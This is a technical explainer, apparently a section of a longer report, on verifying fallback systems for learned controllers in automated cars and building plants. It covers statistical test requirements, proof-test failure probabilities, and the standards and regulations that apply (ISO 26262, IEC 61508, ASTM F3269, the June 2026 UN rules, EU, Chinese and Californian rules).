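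Splitting a safety requirement changes how rigorously developers must guard against design errors, but *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) points out that it does not relax the limits on random hardware failures. The paper adds that companies have not always applied the method as the standard intended. Splitting a requirement also does not show how often two perception systems will overlook the same pedestrian. Developers need separate evidence for such mistakes because ISO (2018) excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems from this part of the standard.

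### What a test can prove

The calculation used earlier for driver tests also applies to a fallback. A fallback that fails once in 100 tests has a 5% chance of passing about 300 independent tests in a row. If a fallback passes all 300, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100. The number of tests required is roughly 3 divided by the failure probability for 95% confidence, and 4.6 divided by that probability for 99%. Part 7 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2000) gives the following figures.

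| Failure probability to rule out | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

The last row matches the target for the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 tests for 99% confidence in that target.

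To pass reliably, a fallback must fail much less often than the claim allows. One that fails once in 300 tests on average has only a 37% chance of passing all 300, and one that fails once in 1,000 has a 74% chance. A test plan can allow for one failure and still support the claim, but it must do so from the start and include about 473 tests. Developers cannot fix a fault and still count the earlier successes, because the corrected software is a new version.

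A fallback that passes every test may still fail in use. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes an estimate of the failure probability that divides the number of failures plus one by the number of tests plus two. After 300 tests without a failure, the estimate is 1/302, or about 0.33%. This is an average estimate, whereas the 1% figure is an upper limit that holds with 95% confidence.

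### Why the tests must resemble real rescues

The calculation holds only if the tests have the same mix of conditions as real rescues. Suppose one in five rescues of a cooling plant happens on a hot day near full load, and the fallback fails in one in ten of those but never in milder weather. It fails in 2% of rescues overall, yet it would pass any number of tests on mild days. If the tests matched the real mix, it would have only a 0.2% chance of passing all 300.

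Learned controllers tend to need a fallback in unusual or difficult conditions, so ordinary operation does not provide the right mix of situations for testing one. Car developers can start with recordings of moments when the monitor intervened or should have, and reproduce them in simulation or on a track. They also need to test situations that the fleet has not yet encountered.

Someone has to judge whether each intervention was necessary. A safe outcome after braking does not show that the car needed to brake, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Developers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, including how other drivers might have reacted, and the answer depends on their model. Logs should also distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. Salako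 and Muhammad show that records without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively.

The tests must also be independent. A monitor that checks ten commands a second makes 50,000 checks in 83 minutes, but many of them concern almost the same scene. If it misses a stalled van in one check, it will probably miss it in the next. Counting each encounter with a van as one test is more realistic. Running 300 slightly different simulations of one encounter provides much less evidence than simulating 300 different encounters.

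### Testing a fallback that rarely acts

A fallback that passed every test when new can develop a fault that nobody notices until a rescue. Process engineers look for such faults with proof tests, which make the safety function act at regular intervals. If faults arise at a constant rate λ and each test finds every fault, then on average a fault has existed for half the test interval T when a test finds it. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore about

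λT / 2.

Suppose the valve on a backup cooling circuit sticks once in 50 years, so λ is 0.02 a year. A yearly test gives an average failure probability of 1%, a monthly test gives less than 0.1%, and a test every three years gives 3%. The formula is accurate only when λT is small.

Real tests miss some faults. A test might show that the valve opens but not that enough cold water flows through it. If the yearly test finds 90% of faults and the rest remain until the next ten-yearly overhaul, the average failure probability nearly doubles to 1.9%. The 61508 Association (2024), an industry group that promotes the standard, includes imperfect tests and common causes in its training on these calculations.

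Cars can test some hardware much more often, for example by briefly applying the second brake unit whenever the car starts. Pulling over with half the sensors disabled is harder to test on a public road, so developers have to test it elsewhere. Repeated proof tests also cannot find a design error that appears only in untested conditions, such as a fallback that fails in heavy rain but is only ever tested in dry weather.

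### The objection that learned controllers have no stable failure rate

All these calculations use rates, and critics object that a learned controller has no fixed rate to measure. It may need the fallback once every 10,000 hours in one city and once every 500 in another, and retraining can introduce new errors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says developers probably can't feasibly use data from earlier versions of machine-learning software to support a reliability claim for a new one. IEC 61508 already lets developers combine operating experience from several sites for such a claim only if the software is identical and the conditions are similar.

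One response is to replace the measured rescue rate with a pessimistic bound. If a controller appears to need a rescue every 10,000 hours, the designer can assume it needs one every 1,000. To keep dangerous failures at one per million hours, the fallback may then fail only once in 1,000 rescues instead of once in 100. Showing this takes 3,000 successful tests instead of 300.

The fallback's failure probability also needs an upper bound, because it depends on which rescues the controller requires. Suppose a controller needs 90 rescues on dry roads and 10 on wet roads per million hours. The fallback fails once in 1,000 dry rescues and once in 20 wet ones, which gives 0.59 dangerous failures per million hours. An update then cuts dry rescues to five but leaves wet ones unchanged. Total rescues fall by 85%, but dangerous failures fall by only 14%, to about 0.51. Multiplying the new rescue rate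 by the fallback's old average failure probability would give only 0.09. Assuming that every rescue is as difficult as a wet one gives 0.75, which remains a safe upper limit if the mix of dry and wet rescues changes again.

Another reply is to give old evidence partial weight. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise the common practice of either keeping all the old evidence or discarding it. They consider a car that has driven through winter and will now drive in summer, when difficult conditions are less common. The assessor starts with 80% confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

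In one numerical example, 200 summer scenarios without failure give at least 84.4% confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 successful winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, roughly the same increase as 120 more summer scenarios would give, and further winter scenarios soon stop adding confidence. The method depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, and in this form it does not cover software updates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends similar methods to new software versions, but the assessor must still justify a belief about how the new version compares with the old. That is difficult for a retrained network, which may improve on average but get worse at recognising closed lanes.

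Monitoring in service can show when an assumption has become wrong. The guidance to IEC 61511 calls for regular reviews of demand and failure rates, and for a possible change of safety integrity level if demands are more frequent than expected. Suppose a fleet drives a million hours a month and normally needs 100 rescues. Chance alone would typically move that count by about ten either way, so a rise to 150 after an update would stand out within a month. A rise in the fallback's own failure rate is much harder to detect. If its failures double from an average of one a month to two, there is still a 41% chance of seeing one or none in the next month. The count of rescues also leaves out cases where the monitor didn't detect that one was needed, so developers need to examine crashes and near misses too.

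Updating a few cars at a time limits the harm during this period, and so does retesting before release. IEC 61508 describes an impact analysis that determines whether engineers must recheck only the changed module, every module the change affects or the whole system. If only the learned controller has changed, tests of the fallback's hardware can remain valid, but developers should check whether the fallback now has to step in under different conditions. If they retrain a fallback that is itself a neural network, they need a new set of tests for it too.

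The objection therefore applies most strongly to measured failure rates for the learned controller, and less to those for a simple fallback whose software rarely changes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that simple protection software may be free of faults, but that nobody can expect this of driving software that relies on machine learning. If developers can verify a braking routine completely, they have a reason to trust it beyond the number of tests it has passed.

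## What standards and regulators require

The standards and laws that apply determine how much of this evidence a developer must produce. Engineering standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires them. Regulations are mandatory once they take effect. Most regulations for automated cars are new, and most codes for building equipment predate learned controllers.

### Engineering standards

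ASTM F3269, the aircraft standard for runtime assurance, describes a learned controller surrounded by simpler parts more directly than any standard for cars or buildings. The developer surrounds the untrusted part, known in the standard as the "complex function", with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. As in Simplex, only these surrounding parts need the full level of assurance. The architecture also suits cars, but the recovery function is harder to build because a car has to stop among other traffic, whereas a small aircraft can often climb or circle while someone decides what to do.

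The other main standards concern AI or automated driving more broadly.

| Standard | Scope | What it means for a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI and safety functions in any industry | Suggests limits, supervision or a different second channel around AI that ordinary methods cannot verify |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards in cars that arise without a fault | Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then improve the function or restrict its use |
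| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Developers derive safety requirements for the AI and argue that it meets them, together with the measures around it |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Automated products that nobody supervises | Developers write a safety case that covers faults and degraded operation |

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. It assigns AI a usage level based on how the AI relates to the safety function. A neural network that carries out the safety function is at level A. One that is outside the function but can affect it is at level C, and one that engineers have isolated so that it cannot affect the function is at level D. For example, a learned controller that picks chiller setpoints would be at level C if bad setpoints made the high-pressure cut-out act more often. The cut-out is the safety function in this case, and engineers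 can verify it by ordinary methods. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 is also an interim document, because ISO has to replace or withdraw a publicly available specification (PAS) within six years.

UL 4600 is built around the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe in the conditions it is meant for. For example, a developer might claim that a car travelling at 20 metres per second will stop before any stalled van, even in rain. The evidence could be brake tests on wet roads that support the stopping distance of 74.7 metres calculated earlier, and sensor tests showing that the car detects vans from 80 metres. An assessor might then ask about a hill that hides the van until the car is 60 metres away. The developer would have to limit the speed there to 17.8 metres per second or remove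 the road from the car's domain. UL 4600 lists many such topics for the developer to consider and calls for an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a design or set a pass mark.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted for two sets of rules on automated driving, which have the same technical requirements but different legal effects.

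Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records 12 votes in favour, including China, the European Union and the United States, and three abstentions. The regulation was established on the day of the vote, but it does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA (2026) explained before the vote that each party is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, or to give written notice if it cannot.

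Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other countries recognise the approval. It covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had put the wait at roughly one month, which is inconsistent with the six-month notice.

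Both texts require the manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, present a safety case, monitor its cars in service and fit a data recorder. The performance requirements are general, and the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, found none that were quantitative. For example, the system's driving must not cause a collision, and the system must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. Uber's test car in Tempe would have failed the second requirement, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when braking could only reduce the impact. The manufacturer has to show that the remaining risk is not "unreasonable". It can use the failure calculations in the previous section to do this, but it has to justify the target rate itself.

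### Failures and mitigated risk conditions

The Global Technical Regulation requires a description of how each automated feature responds to failures. Possible responses include a fallback, redundant equipment, a second system of a different kind, and switching off some automated functions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the last amendments before the vote. One of the regulation's few figures, in an annex of test scenarios, is the deceleration during a fallback. An amendment of May 2026 set it at 4 metres per second squared, the same value as in Regulation 157's basic manoeuvre (GlobalAutoRegs gives the wording).

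The rules specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how it gets there or where it stops. The accompanying draft guidance, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, expects the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. These places differ greatly in risk. In the earlier example, waiting half an hour in the lane was more than seven times as dangerous as waiting at the kerb. BSI's *Enabling safe adoption of automated vehicles through best practice* similarly says that current standards do not cover the variety of real situations, and suggests that the event that triggered the stop should help determine the manoeuvre.

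A manufacturer could therefore comply with the text with a car whose only fallback is to stop in its lane, if its safety case persuaded the authority that this was reasonable on the roads in question. Whether the authority should accept that depends partly on the guidance, which the forum may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

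### The fallback user

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a vendor's summary, explains that the rules divide automated features by whether they rely on a fallback user, a person who must resume driving on request. The system must check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the car must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself.

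It is difficult to decide when a person is ready to take over. In the text, being "suitably engaged" involves looking at the area relevant to driving and touching the steering wheel. Some drivers in Victor and colleagues' track test did both and still crashed. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a stricter test (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The person would have to be physically able to reach the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. The second condition comes closer to testing whether the person understands that they have to act.

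The same group wants the car to reduce its control gradually as the person takes over, much like the bumpless transfer between controllers described earlier, and to take control back if the vehicle becomes unsafe. It also wants the car to suspend any films and similar activities it provides as soon as the handover begins. Regulation 157 already requires this for its lane-keeping systems, so the newer text is weaker than the older one on this point until it is amended.

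The drafters have not settled how the final stop should differ between the two kinds of feature. SAE International argued in April 2026 that both must aim to stop in a safe and lawful place after leaving their domain (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). A few days later, experts recommended that the guidance omit a passage on the differences because the drafting group had not fully explored them (GlobalAutoRegs 2026).

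### Which failures manufacturers must report

Manufacturers must report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed to reach. SAE International pointed out in April that the draft did not require a report if the car reached that condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define. The draft also did not require one if the car came into conflict with other traffic on the way, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In September 2026, after the June vote, a British paper still listed the definition of the condition among the open questions, along with reporting and recording after a car reaches that condition.

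In the Wuhan stoppage, each car standing in a fast lane had reached a stable stop, so none had failed in the sense of this category. The fault behind the stoppage might still have been reportable as a system failure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a draft revised in August, includes among such failures a loss of redundancy, degraded computing and hardware failures that compromise the car's ability to do all the driving. Collisions are reportable separately, as "critical occurrences".

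To calculate how often a fallback fails, an authority also needs to know how many times it worked. Three failed stops in 30 attempts would be alarming, while three in 3,000 would meet the SIL 2 requirement in the previous section, at least as an average. Reports of vehicles stopping in unsafe places would add information that neither count contains.

The June 2026 amendments require the recorder to capture images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In the Cruise crash, a recording triggered by the impact would have included the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and most of the dragging, but not the Cruise car's final stop at 8.8 seconds. A second recording, triggered for example by the wheel-speed fault at 5.8 seconds, would have captured the rest.

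GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with final drafts due by January 2029. Japan has asked the group to consider end-to-end models, because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce and investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. Independent limits and a simple backup reduce the inspection problem, since an authority can inspect those parts, but they do not help explain why the model had to be overridden. The Netherlands has suggested regulating how developers manage AI, including data, testing and changes, instead of approving each updated model again. This would save work, but the developer's change control would have to catch any new errors that a new approval might have found.

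### European and Chinese vehicle rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is binding for fully automated vehicles in the EU, and its latest consolidated version dates from March 2026. The original text covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on fixed routes between two points, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer has to describe how the system handles failures, what minimal risk manoeuvre it uses and when it requests help from a remote operator. Under the regulation, risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Assessors can use this as a benchmark, but only with a measurement of the risk of manual driving.

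A remote operator under these rules may not drive the vehicle. Once it has stopped after a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may ask it to move at up to 6 km/h to a better place nearby, if this is safe. The Cruise car moved off by itself almost at once and reached about twice that speed. The European definition describes an arrangement in which a person has time to look before the vehicle moves, though it does not forbid a movement like the Cruise car's.

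China's standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, is also mandatory. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. If the fallback user of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes as part of it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 157's basic manoeuvre requires only a stop in the lane. China's representative told the UN drafters that the national rules build on the global text and add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

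### California and the US government

In April 2026, California revised its rules for companies that test or operate automated vehicles in the state. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) lists what a company must record about each failure that affects driving: the time, the coordinates and every underlying cause, chosen from nine options that include software, hardware, construction and loss of communication. An official could use these details to see that many cars had failed in one district within minutes of each other, which a monthly total would not show. Manufacturers of privately owned cars must also report each instance. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department added the term "end user" for someone who owns or leases an automated vehicle but is not its manufacturer.

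A 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, requires that from July 2026 a company respond within two minutes to a message from emergency officials by directing its cars to leave or avoid an area. Compliance depends on the fallback, because a car that has stopped in its lane after a fault, or has lost its connection, may be unable to move as directed. The state can also act through its permits, as it did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

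The US government has no comparable rules for automated driving systems. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which makes it hard to turn a safety case into a standard. Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, though the text may influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026 that has not become law, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

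NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance for manufacturers. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that is due to run for a year. The proposed chapters of the guidance include remote assistance, construction zones, behaviour after a crash, interactions with emergency services and safety cases. These topics match most of the driverless-car failures described earlier.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

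The EU's AI Act requires AI systems it classifies as high-risk to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults (Article 15). Providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this but do not have to, and the article sets no standard for how quickly or reliably a backup must work. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

The article will not apply directly to cars even then, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval laws. It directs the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws. The Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles is much more specific about fallbacks than the article is.

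Article 15 could matter more for some buildings, because the Act's high-risk uses include AI that serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure or of the heating supply. A learned controller that protects a large data centre from overheating might qualify, but one that saves energy in an office, with a thermostat and interlocks below it, normally would not.

### Building codes

Building equipment codes regulate protective devices regardless of which program controls the equipment. ASHRAE Standard 15 covers the safety of refrigeration systems, including the pressure-limiting devices that stop a compressor. ASME CSD-1, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers devices on automatically fired boilers, such as the cut-off that stops the burner when the water level is too low. NFPA 90A, a fire standard, requires smoke detectors that shut down the fans in larger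 ventilation systems. These American standards become binding when a state or city adopts them, and other countries have equivalents.

Such codes protect a building well against physically dangerous commands but offer little protection against lesser errors, such as keeping a server hall slightly too warm or leaving a stale command in place. ASHRAE Guideline 36 contains detailed control sequences for conventional systems, which an owner could specify as the fallback. The guideline is voluntary, and rules written specifically for learned building control appear to be rare. In practice, the owner's contract has to set the limits on setpoints, the heartbeat timer and the tests of the handover.

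### Prescribed behaviour or a safety case

Regulation 157 mostly prescribes how the car must behave. A test engineer can ignore a takeover request and measure when the car begins to slow down and how hard it brakes, and a second laboratory should get the same result. Manufacturers know in advance what they have to achieve, and buyers can tell what approval means.

Prescribed rules go out of date quickly, however. The speed limit in Regulation 157 more than doubled within two years of the regulation taking effect. When the UN forum adopted the new rules in June, it also adopted amendments to about 90 older regulations so that they would still apply to automated vehicles, including those with no driver's controls. A fixed rule can also require the wrong response. The Cruise car injured the pedestrian underneath it by following a rule to pull over after a collision.

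A safety case can cover designs that the rules' writers did not foresee. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, supports the UN draft's focus on performance instead of prescription, and carmakers' associations have welcomed its flexibility. Critics can reply that the result depends on the assessor. The Cruise car's response would have looked reasonable in a safety case unless the assessor had asked what the software does when a person is under the car. Under mutual recognition, a weak assessment in one country can also put cars on the roads of others.

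Regulation 185 gives assessors incomplete guidance. A British paper of September 2026 found that some of the regulation's requirements have no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. Britain is also considering whether a supplier could obtain approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeated audits, but a fallback uses both the supplier's software and the manufacturer's brakes, so neither company may be able to show on its own that the car will stop.

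Supporters answer that monitoring in service will correct mistaken approvals. The European Commission tested several measurements that might give early warning, using records of human driving that included 1,402 crashes. When one crash and one stretch of normal driving are picked at random, following distance identifies the crash 88.3% of the time and time to collision 83.2%, compared with 50% by chance. Such measures could reveal a deteriorating controller before it causes many crashes, although they might miss a rare failure of the fallback.

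Combining prescribed tests with a safety case is easier to justify than relying on either alone. Regulators can foresee failures such as an unresponsive driver, a failed brake unit or a dropped connection, and prescribe a test for each. The safety case can then cover situations that nobody listed. China's rules, which add more detailed requirements to the global text, come closest to this combination. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

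### Criteria that recur

Although the documents differ in form and legal force, similar criteria for a fallback recur in them.

| Criterion | Example of a requirement | Typical way to fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Split safety requirements under ISO 26262 need sufficiently independent elements | The controller and backup share a camera or power supply |
| Sufficient authority | The switch in ASTM F3269 can replace the complex function's command | Another program keeps a higher priority over the same valve |
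| Timely detection | Regulation 157 requires a takeover request as soon as the system detects an unexpected event | The monitor reacts after the car has left the recoverable set |
| Tested performance | The UN rules combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads | Tests cover mild weather but rescues happen in heat or rain |
| Defined limits of use | The UN rules require a description of roads, weather and other conditions | The car cannot tell that it has left those conditions |

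A fallback can fail one criterion while meeting the rest. For example, a well-tested emergency brake with its own radar has independence and authority, but if it detects pedestrians poorly at night, the designer must restrict night driving or add another sensor.

All five cover a single vehicle or plant, so tests based on them will not show what happens when many cars stop at once. California's two-minute rule addresses part of this problem, and a British proposal would add requirements for how a car behaves when expected remote support does not arrive.
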